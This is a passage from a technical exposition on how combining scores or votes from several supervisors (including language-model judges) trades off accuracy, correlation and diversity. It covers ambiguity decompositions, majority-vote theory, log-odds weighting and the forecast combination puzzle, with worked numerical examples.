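(average member's squared error)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average product of two different members' errors).

In the first example, the errors are 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. Their products are −0.02, −0.03 and 0.06, with an average of 0.0033. The formula gives 0.0467/3 + 2/3 × 0.0033 = 0.0178, as before. Supervisor A's error partly cancels the other two because it has the opposite sign. If we average the formula over many items, the squared error that remains in a large panel is the average product of two members' errors, whether those errors come from a lasting bias or from chance variation in one training run.

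### Why more disagreement need not mean less error

Because the ambiguity enters the identity with a minus sign, choosing supervisors that disagree more reduces the ensemble's error if the average member's error stays the same. Krogh and Vedelsby include this condition when they recommend increasing ambiguity, but it is easy to overlook, and changes that increase disagreement often make the members less accurate.

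Brown and colleagues show how the two quantities are connected. The expected error of the average member and the expected ambiguity both contain the average variance plus the spread of the members' expected scores. The shared part cancels when one quantity is subtracted from the other, so increasing it does not in itself reduce the panel's error. If all the members have the same expected score, the expected ambiguity is

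(1 − 1/n) × (average variance − average covariance).

A developer can therefore increase the ambiguity either by lowering the covariance, which reduces the panel's expected squared error, or by raising the variance, which increases that error. The table compares three panels of three supervisors, all with a bias of 5 points.

| | Variance | Covariance | Average member's error | Ambiguity | Error of the mean |
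|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 100 | 30 | 125 | 46.7 | 78.3 |
| Unrelated errors | 100 | 0 | 125 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Noisier supervisors | 200 | 60 | 225 | 93.3 | 131.7 |

The last panel has twice the ambiguity of the first, and its mean has a much larger error. Its supervisors are noisier but just as correlated as before.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, found this mistaken inference in one of Page's lectures. Page said that a crowd can have a large error only if its members are wrong on average and their diversity is small. The first condition is necessary, but the second is not, because diversity can also be large if the average error is larger still. In Romaniega's example, two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.5. When their diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14, the squared error of their mean rises from 0.0025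 to 0.1056, because the average squared error of their estimates rises more, from about 0.04 to 0.25.

Romaniega acknowledges that Page avoids the mistake elsewhere. In *The Diversity Bonus*, Page recommends choosing the group whose diversity is closest to its average error, rather than simply the most diverse group. By the identity, that group's mean has the lowest error. The advice is sound, but following it requires knowing the correct answers.

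A different and better-known theorem by Lu Hong and Page does not support the inference either. It gives conditions under which a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual solvers. In their model, the solvers take turns improving a shared proposal. No solver makes the proposal worse, and whenever it falls short of the best solution, some solver can improve it. Averaging lacks this safeguard, because a bad score can move the mean further from the truth.

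In Wood and colleagues' experiments, greater diversity sometimes meant a better ensemble and sometimes did not. They trained decision trees, which predict by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, to estimate house prices. Adding more trees of the same depth left the average bias and variance unchanged, so the whole improvement came from greater diversity. When they kept ten trees and made them deeper, average bias, average variance and diversity all changed, so diversity alone no longer determined the result. In another experiment, they compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks that recognised handwritten digits, using a loss with a similar decomposition. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because each was more accurate.

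Brown and colleagues describe a way to manage this trade-off during training. They subtract the ensemble's ambiguity, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, from each model's loss. The models learn separately when the weight is 0 and train as if they were parts of a single large model when it is 1. The best weight usually has to be found by experiment. The method also requires correct labels and control over every model's training, so it can't improve a panel of language models that are already trained.

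Evidence from human forecasters also gives little support to the inference. Reia and Fontanari found that the mean forecast of American economic output was less accurate when economists disagreed more. The correlation between spread and error was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter, 0.25 two quarters ahead and 0.14 four quarters ahead. These correlations do not show that disagreement does harm, because simulated unbiased forecasters had even higher ones, from 0.37 to 0.44. The mean of widely scattered forecasts is less certain. Some quarters are also harder to forecast, which increases both disagreement and error.

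A developer choosing a panel needs to compare different groups on the same item. Nobre and Fontanari did this by drawing 10,000 random groups of each size from the students' guesses. For the jar of sweets, the correlation between a group's diversity and its error lay between −0.01 and 0.07. For the paper strip, the correlation fell from 0.28 in groups of ten to −0.11 in groups of 60. A group's diversity was almost no guide to its accuracy, but this is weak evidence about panels of different AI models because the groups overlapped heavily and came from one population of students.

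## Diversity under majority voting and other losses

The ambiguity decomposition applies only to squared error, with the mean as the combiner. Many developers instead score supervisors by penalising confident wrong probabilities or counting wrong labels. Wood and colleagues showed that many other losses have a similar decomposition, each with its own combiner.

### One combiner for each loss

Write ℓ(y, q) for the loss when the correct answer is y and the prediction is q. The centroid of a panel's predictions q₁, …, qₙ is the value z that minimises the average of ℓ(z, qᵢ). It is the single prediction closest to all the members', with the loss as the measure of distance. If the panel uses its centroid q̄ as the combined prediction, then for a suitable loss

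ℓ(y, q̄) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y, qᵢ) − (1/n) Σ ℓ(q̄, qᵢ).

The panel's loss equals its members' average loss minus the average distance between the centroid and the members. That distance is never negative and doesn't depend on the correct answer y.

A loss is suitable if a single model's expected loss splits into noise, bias and variance, and the variance doesn't depend on the label. A large family called the Bregman divergences, which includes squared error, has this property. Averaging the identity over repeated training runs gives

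expected panel loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

With y* for the best possible prediction and cᵢ for the centroid of supervisor i's predictions across training runs, the terms are:

- noise, E[ℓ(y, y*)], the loss that remains even for the best possible prediction because the label itself is partly random
- average bias, (1/n) Σ ℓ(y*, cᵢ)
- average variance, (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(cᵢ, qᵢ)]
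- diversity, E[(1/n) Σ ℓ(q̄, qᵢ)].

For squared loss, the centroid is the arithmetic mean, and diversity is the expected ambiguity. For the earlier panel of three supervisors with an ambiguity of 46.7, the expected error is 25 + 100 − 46.7 = 78.3, which matches the result of Ueda and Nakano's formula. Opposite biases cancel in Ueda and Nakano's bias term, whereas Wood and colleagues average the squared biases and count the cancellation as diversity.

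If the supervisors are retrained copies of one design, their diversity can't exceed their average variance, so adding copies never removes bias. Wood and colleagues' house-price experiments came close to this limit using bagging, which trains each member on a different random resample of the training data. Thirty bagged decision trees of unlimited depth had a squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was average bias. Diversity had already cancelled nearly all the variance, so more trees of the same kind could hardly have helped.

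### Combining probabilities

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for probabilities. When each item has one correct label, it equals −ln of the probability the supervisor gave that label. Its centroid is the normalised geometric mean, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each label, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two labels, the centroid's odds are the geometric mean of the members' odds.

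Suppose supervisor A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and supervisor B gives it 0.5. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, with a geometric mean of 3 to 1, so the combined probability is 0.75.

| | Probability of "yes" | Loss if "yes" is correct | Loss if "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 0.90 | 0.1054 | 2.3026 |
| Supervisor B | 0.50 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| Average member | – | 0.3993 | 1.4979 |
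| Normalised geometric mean | 0.75 | 0.2877 | 1.3863 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.3567 | 1.2040 |

The geometric mean's loss is 0.1116 below the members' average loss whichever label is correct, so a developer can calculate the gain from the two probabilities alone. The arithmetic mean's cross-entropy loss is also never above the members' average, but its gain depends on the label. It is 0.0426 if "yes" is correct and 0.2939 if "no" is.

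Neither combiner is better in both columns. The centroid is the combiner that makes the decomposition exact, and Wood and colleagues don't claim that it is more accurate than the others. The geometric mean gives extreme probabilities a lot of weight. If two supervisors give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.001, the normalized geometric mean is 0.30 and the arithmetic mean is 0.60. This weighting helps if the third supervisor has noticed something decisive and hurts if it is overconfident.

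### Why votes have no such identity

A developer who only counts wrong labels is using 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The centroid is then the most common label, because the fewest members disagree with it. If the identity held here, the majority vote's error would equal the members' average error minus the share of members who disagree with the vote.

Suppose five supervisors split 3–2, so the dissenting share is 0.4. If the majority is right, the average member's error is 0.4 and the identity gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which is the vote's actual error. If the majority is wrong, the average member's error is 0.6 and the identity gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but the vote's actual error is 1.

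Wood and colleagues' Theorem 10 states that under 0/1 loss, the difference between the average member's error and the ensemble's error must depend on the correct label, whichever combiner is used. The proof uses the same 60/40 split. Following the majority gives a difference of 0.4 if the majority is right and −0.4 if it is wrong. Following the minority gives −0.6 and 0.6 in the same two cases. With more than two labels, a combiner could also choose a label that nobody voted for, but the difference would still depend on the correct label.

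A developer therefore can't tell from disagreement alone whether a vote helped. Supervisors can cast the same votes on two sets of items, and voting can improve accuracy on one set and reduce it on the other. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs some correct labels or an assumption about how often majorities are wrong.

For losses like this one, Wood and colleagues replace each quantity with its effect on the error, extending an idea that Gareth James and Trevor Hastie published in 1997. The bias effect is the extra error from using a supervisor's most common answer across training runs instead of the best possible answer. The variance effect is the extra error from using a single run's answer instead of the most common one. The diversity effect is the members' average error minus the ensemble's error. The table applies these definitions to two items and a panel of three retrained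 copies whose errors on each item are independent.

| | Each copy is wrong 30% of the time | Each copy is wrong 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias effect | 0 | 1 |
| Average variance effect | 0.300 | −0.300 |
| Diversity effect (subtracted) | 0.084 | −0.084 |
| **Vote's error** | **0.216** | **0.784** |

On the second item, the most common answer is wrong, so variation between runs helps a single supervisor by sometimes producing the right answer. Voting removes some of that variation, so the diversity effect is negative. The effects always add up to the vote's error because the intermediate terms cancel. They account for an error after it has been measured but don't predict it.

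### Good and bad diversity

For two labels, the diversity effect has a simple interpretation. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, proved that

vote's error = average member's error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the share of all votes that dissent from a correct majority, and bad diversity is the share that dissent from a wrong majority. With three supervisors, each item falls into one of four cases.

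| Right votes | Average member's error | Vote's error | What the dissent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | No dissent |
| 2 of 3 | 1/3 | 0 | Good: the vote overrules one mistake |
| 1 of 3 | 2/3 | 1 | Bad: the vote wastes one right answer |
| 0 of 3 | 1 | 1 | No dissent |

The formula shows how panels with the same accuracy and the same amount of dissent can have very different error rates under majority voting. In three of the patterns that Kuncheva and colleagues listed for classifiers with an error rate of 0.4, a fifth of the votes dissent. If all the dissent is good, the vote's error is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If half is good and half is bad, the two cancel and the error stays at 0.4. If it is all bad, the error is 0.6.

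Brown and Kuncheva also measured good and bad diversity in a simulation. Their classifiers were random straight lines for separating the dark and light squares of a tilted checkerboard. One pool held 2,000 lines that were barely better than chance, and another held the best 2,000 of 8,000. Both kinds of diversity varied widely between panels of three, so much of the outcome depended on luck, but they were stable in panels of 1,001. Panels from the weaker pool improved more on their average member, but they still made more errors than panels from the stronger pool.

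### Measures of diversity

Researchers had long hoped for a single number that would identify good panels. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten candidates, all calculated from which members were right on which items. Four of them compare members in pairs. The two imaginary supervisors that were both right on 680 of 1,000 items, both wrong on 80 and each alone wrong on 120 had an error correlation of 0.25. For the same pair, Yule's Q, which multiplies the two counts of shared outcomes and the two counts of split outcomes, is

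(680 × 80 − 120 × 120) / (680 × 80 + 120 × 120) = 0.58.

Their disagreement rate is 24%, and their double-fault rate, the share of items both get wrong, is 8%. The other six measures describe the whole panel. One of them is how much the share of correct votes varies across items.

In simulated panels where all members were about equally accurate and all pairs were about equally dependent, each diversity measure strongly predicted the vote's gain over the best member, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value. The relationship was weaker when dependence could differ between pairs. Across all 563 ways for three classifiers to be right on 18 of 30 items each, the correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.74.

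Trained classifiers gave much weaker results. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 panels of three classifiers that judged whether a breast tumour was malignant, each member using different measurements of the tumour's cells. No diversity measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the vote's gain over the best member. By double fault and one other measure, less diverse panels tended to gain more, the opposite of what was expected. The gains in this experiment were small, which makes them hard to predict.

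One of their examples shows that a diversity measure based on how evenly the votes split can fail completely to distinguish accurate panels from inaccurate ones. The measure gives the highest possible diversity to a panel of two classifiers that are always right and one that is always wrong, whose majority vote is always right. It gives the same score to a panel of one classifier that is always right and two that are always wrong, whose majority vote is always wrong.

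Later experiments in *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* contradict the finding of no clear link between common diversity measures and ensemble performance. Wood and colleagues' results suggest why studies can disagree. When they only added members of the same kind to a bagged ensemble, their cross-entropy measure of diversity explained more than 99% of the variation in how far the ensemble's error rate fell below the average member's. When they kept the number of trees at ten and changed their depth, the measure explained only 59% of that variation, because the members were changing.

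Diversity is therefore a good guide when nothing else varies, as when a developer adds more copies of one supervisor, but a poor guide for choosing between supervisors that differ in quality, like the small and larger digit-recognition networks that Wood and colleagues compared.

### When disagreement is large enough

Theorem 10 still allows guarantees that rest on an assumption about wrong majorities. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, found one. Let W be the share of a panel's members that are wrong on an item. They call the panel competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2,

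P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t).

Among close votes, the majority must be right at least as often as it is wrong or tied, however widely "close" is defined. The condition applies to the panel's votes as a whole, not to any one member's accuracy. It resembles Dietrich and Spiekermann's tendency to competence, but is more lenient in that extra narrow wins for the right label can make up for a shortage of wider ones.

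A competent panel's majority vote is at least as accurate as its average member. If the panel isn't competent, the vote's error rate can be almost twice the average member's. For example, suppose 50 of 101 supervisors are always right and the other 51 are all wrong on the same tenth of the items. The average error rate is 5.05%, but the vote is wrong on 10% of items.

Competence is sufficient but not necessary for the majority vote to do at least as well as the average member. Suppose that 10% of the members are wrong on each of 80% of the items, and 70% are wrong on each of the rest. This panel fails the competence condition at t = 0.3, but its majority vote is wrong on 20% of items, while the average member is wrong on 22%.

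To find out how much voting helps, Theisen and colleagues compare two quantities. The improvement rate is the share of the average member's error that voting removes. The disagreement–error ratio is the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree, divided by the average member's error. For a competent panel choosing among K labels,

ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K−1)/K) × ratio − (3K−4)/K.

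With two labels, the lower bound is the ratio minus 1. Suppose the average error is 20%. If two random members disagree on 10% of items, the ratio is 0.5 and voting removes at most half of the error. If they disagree on 30%, the ratio is 1.5 and voting removes at least half. At a ratio of 1, the bounds allow voting to remove anything from none of the error to all of it.

The upper bound holds because voting can correct a member only on items where that member disagrees with the majority, and a random member disagrees with the majority no more often than with another random member.

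For two labels, the lower bound follows from the average error e and the disagreement rate d. Two members disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so both are wrong with probability e − d/2. In a competent panel, the vote's error is at most twice that probability, or 2e − d. Voting therefore reduces the error by at least d − e, and dividing by e gives the bound. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) replaces the factor of 2 with a coefficient called polarization, which can be lower than 2 for a particular panel.

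Theisen and colleagues define the disagreement rate in the formula by drawing two members independently, so the same member may be drawn twice, which lowers the rate noticeably in small panels. With three supervisors, it is only two-thirds of the average over pairs of different supervisors. The developer also needs correct labels for a sample of items to estimate the average error and to check that the panel is competent.

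Most of the ensembles tested met the condition. Two of seven groups of BERT models (an early kind of language model) violated it slightly, possibly because the test sets were small. In six of eight other experiments, the correlation between the ratio and the improvement rate was at least 0.96.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the type of model. The team fine-tuned 25 BERT models, each pretrained from different starting weights, on each of the seven language tasks. The ratio was below 1 on every task, and voting helped little. Image classifiers large enough to fit all their training data also tended to have low ratios. Random forests, ensembles of decision trees with extra randomness in how each tree splits the data, gained much more. The BERT models differed only in their random starting points and fine-tuning, so a panel of language models from different developers could have a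 higher ratio.

### Training models to disagree

If the members of an ensemble disagree too little, a developer might try to train them to disagree more. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) tested this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four training methods that reward or penalise disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, an ensemble of three large networks was right 71.5% of the time with ordinary training and 70.2% with the strongest reward for disagreement.

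Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to items that the networks already get right. Suppose four networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.99. They can disagree more only if at least one lowers that probability. If one drops to 0.6, the mean falls to 0.89 and its cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.11. Extra disagreement would be harmless if it affected only the mistakes, but training for that would require knowing in advance where the mistakes will be. In the experiments, most of the items on which disagreement increased were ones an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so they can gain more from extra disagreement.

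This explanation also predicts that large networks will benefit from extra disagreement when they estimate unbounded quantities, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found this benefit.

Choosing different models from an existing pool adds diversity without making any model worse. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles of four from networks with many different designs. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those with mixed designs did slightly better than those with four networks of the same design. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. A developer with a limited budget would have gained more from better members than from more varied ones.

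Later work mostly agrees, with some qualifications. *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff* (2024) found that training networks to be less sensitive to small changes in their weights can make their predictions more alike, which reduces the gain from combining them. *NeuroTrails* (2025) describes networks that share their early layers and then branch. In the most accurate version, the branches disagreed on 14.6% of test items, compared with 15.4% for an ensemble of separate networks and up to 16.0% for less accurate versions. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that increasing diversity alone did not improve ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images.

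In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) compared two sources of disagreement among language model answers to yes-or-no questions. Votes among different GPT and Llama models were typically less accurate than the best model in the group and more accurate than the worst. Asking one model the same question in several wordings and taking the majority answer was consistently more accurate than mixing models.

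## When one more supervisor improves the labels

Whether adding a supervisor improves a panel's labels depends on the supervisor's accuracy, how much its errors overlap with those of the existing members, and how the panel combines its members' outputs. A supervisor that improves an average may be useless in a vote. For both averaging and voting, the developer can calculate the effect of adding a supervisor from a few error rates.

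### Weights for independent votes

Suppose that two labels are equally likely beforehand and that supervisors err independently. If supervisor i is right with probability pᵢ, its "yes" vote multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by pᵢ/(1−pᵢ), and its "no" vote divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the more probable label is the one whose supporters have the larger total weight, where

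wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1−pᵢ)).

No other rule is more accurate than this one, because it chooses the more probable label for every set of votes. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman restated it in 1984. A supervisor with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and the weight falls to 1.10 at 0.75, 0.41 at 0.6 and zero at 0.5. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote for one label counts as evidence for the other. If the labels aren't equally likely before the votes are counted, the developer adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the total for "yes".

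Weighting the votes can help when a simple majority is less accurate than the best supervisor alone. The earlier panel of two supervisors at 0.9 and three at 0.6 is right 87.7% of the time by simple majority. With log-odds weights, the two best supervisors decide the label whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides it otherwise, which raises accuracy to 92.7%.

The best weights sometimes let the expert decide every label alone. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives the example of five reviewers with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best reviewer's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other four weights combined, so the panel is right 90% of the time, the same as that reviewer alone. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. Similarly, adding one weaker voter whose errors are independent of the expert's can never improve the expert's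 labels, because the expert always outweighs it, so the second vote only helps show which labels are less certain.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) measures the strength of an optimally weighted panel by Φ, the sum of (pᵢ − ½)wᵢ over its members. The panel's error rate is at most e^(−Φ/2), and the paper also proves a lower bound on the error rate that falls roughly exponentially in Φ. A supervisor with accuracy 0.9 adds 0.88 to Φ and one with accuracy 0.6 adds 0.04, a ratio of about 22. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many weaker supervisors match a stronger one, since a majority vote needs about 40 independent supervisors with accuracy 0.6 to reach 90% accuracy.

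Log-odds weights count the same evidence several times if supervisors' errors are correlated. Suppose a panel has an expert with 85% accuracy and three identical copies of a supervisor with 70% accuracy. The copies' combined weight is 2.54 and the expert's is 1.73, so the panel always follows the copies and is right only 70% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping correlated voters into blocs, measuring each bloc's accuracy and giving the bloc a single log-odds weight. The three copies then have a combined weight of 0.85, so the panel follows the expert and is right 85% of the time.

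### Adding two voters to an expert

Many pipelines use a simple majority, which gives every supervisor the same weight. Suppose an expert with competence P labels the items alone, and the developer adds two helpers with competence q. The label changes only if both helpers oppose the expert. If all three err independently, the change in accuracy is

(1−P)q² − P(1−q)².

This is positive if and only if

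q/(1−q) > √(P/(1−P)).

Each helper's odds of being right must exceed the square root of the expert's odds. An expert at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so each helper needs odds above 3 to 1, which means a competence above 0.75. If the helpers differ in competence, the product of their odds must exceed the expert's odds.

| Helpers added to an expert at 0.9 | Product of helpers' odds | Majority accuracy |
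|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 2.25 | 79.2% |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 9 | 90.0% |
| 0.85 and 0.65 | 10.5 | 90.8% |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 16 | 92.8% |

Adding voters improves on a less accurate expert more easily. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, the best of three voters is right 70% of the time. If the other two are right 55% and 60% of the time, the majority is right only 67% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the best voter alone. Raising the weakest voter's accuracy from 55% to 65% lifts the majority to 72%, above the best voter's 70%.

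Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, extend the condition to a panel of any odd size. As in Condorcet's theorem, only one-vote splits matter. Under independence, adding two newcomers raises accuracy if and only if the product of their odds exceeds

P(panel is right by one vote) / P(panel is wrong by one vote).

If every existing member has competence p, this ratio is p/(1−p) at every panel size. A panel of 21 supervisors with competence 0.7 therefore gains from two newcomers at 0.6 and 0.65, even though both are less accurate than the existing members. In a mixed panel, the ratio is never higher than the best member's odds and can be much lower. A panel with competences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 is right by one vote on 43.2% of items and wrong by one vote on 7.8%. The ratio is 5.5, so two newcomers of equal competence would each need to be right just over 70% of the time to improve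 the panel.

If errors are correlated, the developer has to replace these products with joint frequencies. The change in accuracy is the share of items on which the panel is wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right, minus the share on which the panel is right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. Adding two identical copies of an 80%-accurate supervisor to the 90%-accurate expert would reduce the panel's accuracy to 80%, because the copies would outvote the expert whenever they disagreed with it. Adding two independent 80%-accurate supervisors would raise it to 92.8%.

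### Adding a score to an average

A second score can improve an expert's scores even though a second vote can't improve the expert's votes, because an average can move part of the way towards the weaker supervisor. Let supervisors A and B have mean squared errors a and b, and let c be the average product of their errors. The plain average of their scores has a mean squared error of

(a + b + 2c) / 4.

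Averaging the labels of supervisors A and B with equal weight gives a lower mean squared error than using A alone if and only if b + 2c < 3a, where a and b are the mean squared errors of A and B, and c is the mean product of their errors. If the errors are unrelated and average out to zero, c is zero, and B can have almost three times A's mean squared error and still improve the labels.

A developer can also give B less than half the weight. With weight w on B and 1 − w on A, the mean squared error is

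(1−w)²a + w²b + 2w(1−w)c.

At w = 0 the slope is 2(c − a), so a small positive weight on B reduces the error if and only if c < a. B's own error b does not appear in this admission test. It affects only the size of the best weight, which is

w* = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c).

Bates and Granger derived this formula for pairs of unbiased forecasts in 1969. The best weight reduces the error by (a − c)²/(a + b − 2c) compared with using A alone. The table uses a = 100 and b = 225, so A's typical error is 10 points and B's is 15.

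| c | Error of plain average | Best weight on B | Error with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 0.31 | 69.2 |
| 30 | 96.3 | 0.26 | 81.5 |
| 75 | 118.8 | 0.14 | 96.4 |
| 120 | 141.3 | −0.24 | 95.3 |

When c is 75, B fails the test for a plain average but should still get a small weight. For unbiased supervisors, *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) expresses the admission test as a limit on correlation. Both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which here is 10/15, or 0.67.

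A worse supervisor can therefore help if its errors are different enough. If B repeats every error A makes and adds unrelated errors, c equals a and B's best weight is zero. If B exaggerates A's errors, c exceeds a and B's best weight is negative, which means moving A's score away from B's. This works only if B also exaggerates A's errors on new items. A developer who rules out negative weights would use A alone.

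The same tests apply to a larger panel if A stands for the panel's current combined score. For a plain average of m supervisors, adding B helps if and only if

c < a − (b − a)/(2m).

With a = 100 and b = 225, c must be below 37.5 when B joins one supervisor and below 93.1 when it joins nine. As the panel grows, B's weight shrinks, so the condition approaches c < a.

Adding a supervisor as accurate as the others can make the labels worse. Suppose supervisors A, B and C are all unbiased and have error variance 1. A's and B's errors are uncorrelated, so their average has a mean squared error of 0.5. C's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with A's and with B's, so adding C to the plain average raises the error to 0.56. C's best weight is zero because the average product of its errors and those of the A and B average is 0.5, which equals that average's own mean squared error. Li and Cai use the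 same comparison for panels with the best non-negative weights, but apply it to the errors that a student inherits.

### Diminishing returns among similar supervisors

Suppose m supervisors are unbiased and equally accurate, with error variance v, and every pair has error correlation ρ. Equal weights are then best, and the mean score has an error of v(ρ + (1−ρ)/m). One more supervisor of the same kind reduces it by

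v(1−ρ) × (1/m − 1/(m+1)) = v(1−ρ) / (m(m+1)).

The error never falls below ρv. At ρ = 0.4, the figures are:

| Supervisors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, as a share of v | 100% | 70% | 60% | 55% | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| Reduction from the newest supervisor | – | 30% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% | – |

The second supervisor achieves half of the total possible reduction in error, whatever the correlation. Once a panel has five members, replacing or improving them usually lowers the error more than adding a sixth. A sixth supervisor would lower the error by 2% of v. Replacing the five with equally accurate supervisors whose correlation is 0.3 would lower it by 8% of v, and reducing each supervisor's error variance by a tenth at the same correlation would lower it by about 5% of v. The correlation in the table is close to the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured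 among nine language-model judges, where the last four judges added only 0.22 effective votes.

### What only trusted labels can show

All of these tests use the supervisors' errors, which a developer can't observe without some trusted labels. In the formula for the best weight, the developer can compute the denominator a + b − 2c without labels, because it is the mean squared difference between A's and B's scores, but needs labels to estimate the numerator a − c.

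Suppose supervisor A scores every item exactly 10 points higher than supervisor B. If the true value is always 2 points below A's score, a weight of 0.8 on A gives a perfect combined score. If the true value is always 2 points above B's score, the perfect weight on A is 0.2. The supervisors' scores are the same in both cases, so even unlimited unlabelled data can't show which weight is right. Li and Cai prove that disagreement between supervisors reveals only how their errors differ, not the error they share.

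Agreement among voters can also be a badly misleading measure of competence when their errors are correlated. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem for marking a true–false exam without an answer key. If voters are independent, those who agree with the majority more often are more competent, so agreement rates can replace scores. But suppose a panel has three identical copies with accuracy 0.6 and two independent experts with accuracy 0.9. The copies always form the majority, and each expert agrees with them only 58% of the time, so ranking the supervisors by agreement would put the least accurate ones first.

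With trusted labels, the admission test for scores is easy to run. a − c is the average, over labelled items, of A's error times (A's score minus B's score). B should get a positive weight if this average is positive, but a small sample may not show whether it is. In the table's third row the true average is 25. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the standard error is about 13 with 100 labelled items and 7 with 400.

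Testing whether a majority vote improves on the expert alone takes a similar number of items. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and two independent helpers are each right 80% of the time. In a sample of 500 items, the helpers should correct about 32 of the expert's labels and spoil about 18. The net gain of 14 correct labels is only about twice its standard error.

Log-odds weights also require estimates of competence, and a supervisor that gets every item in a small sample right would receive an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich suggest a cruder weight for small samples, the observed accuracy minus ½. They also show that no rule based on estimated competences is best for every panel. Their bound on how many labels are sufficient for accurate weights is very cautious. For five supervisors with competence 0.9, it requires about 5,400 labelled items to put all five weights within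 0.5 of their true values with 95% probability, although the usual approximation gives each weight a standard error of 0.24 with only 200 items.

Rough weights often suffice because many different sets of weights produce the same decisions. Abramowitz and colleagues consider a person who is right only 60% of the time and estimates five reviewers' competences from how often each agrees with that person's answers. The best reviewer then appears to have a competence of 0.58 instead of 0.9. The resulting weights are all much too small, but the panel is still right 89.8% of the time, almost as often as with perfect weights. This calculation assumes the person's errors are independent of the reviewers'. If a reference labeller shares a supervisor's mistakes, those mistakes raise the supervisor's estimated competence.

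### Why equal weights often win

Economists have combined forecasts for decades, and a plain average often does better than estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. It is puzzling because equal weights are one of the options, so the best weights can't be worse. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence, including a competition with 100,000 data series in which an equal-weight combination came third for yearly forecasts.

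The usual explanation is that estimated weights are not the best weights. For two supervisors, using w instead of w* adds

(w − w*)² × (a + b − 2c)

to the mean squared error. Equal weights are wrong by a fixed amount, the distance between w* and ½. Estimated weights are wrong by an amount that varies with the sample. If they are right on average and come from separate data, they beat equal weights only when their standard deviation is smaller than that distance. Suppose a = 100, b = 120 and c = 40. The best weight on B is 0.43 and gives an error of 74.3, while equal weights give 75.0. An estimate with a standard deviation above 0.07 would do worse than no estimate at all. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that an estimated weight is often further from the best weight than an equal weight is.

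Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, turn this into a simple rule. Estimating the weights of m forecasters from T past outcomes is worthwhile only if the error of the plain average exceeds the error with the best weights by a percentage greater than about (m−1)/T. In the example, the plain average's error is just under 1% higher, so the developer would need more than 100 labelled items to gain anything. With a = 100, b = 225 and c = 30, it is 18% higher, and a few dozen labels would be ample.

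Elliott and Liao also compared the two methods on forecasts of American economic output. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all made predictions for the same 40 or more quarters. On new data, the plain average did better than estimated weights in about half of the groups. The forecasters had similar accuracy and strongly correlated errors, so even the best weights could improve only slightly on the plain average.

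As a compromise, Bates and Granger recommended weighting each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error and ignoring the correlations, which are hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues report that later studies with more forecasts supported this advice. But when supervisors differ in quality and share many errors, this weighting can do worse than the best supervisor alone. In the earlier table, it gives B a weight of 0.31 whatever the value of c. The combined error is 101 at c = 75, slightly worse than A alone, and 120 at c = 120.

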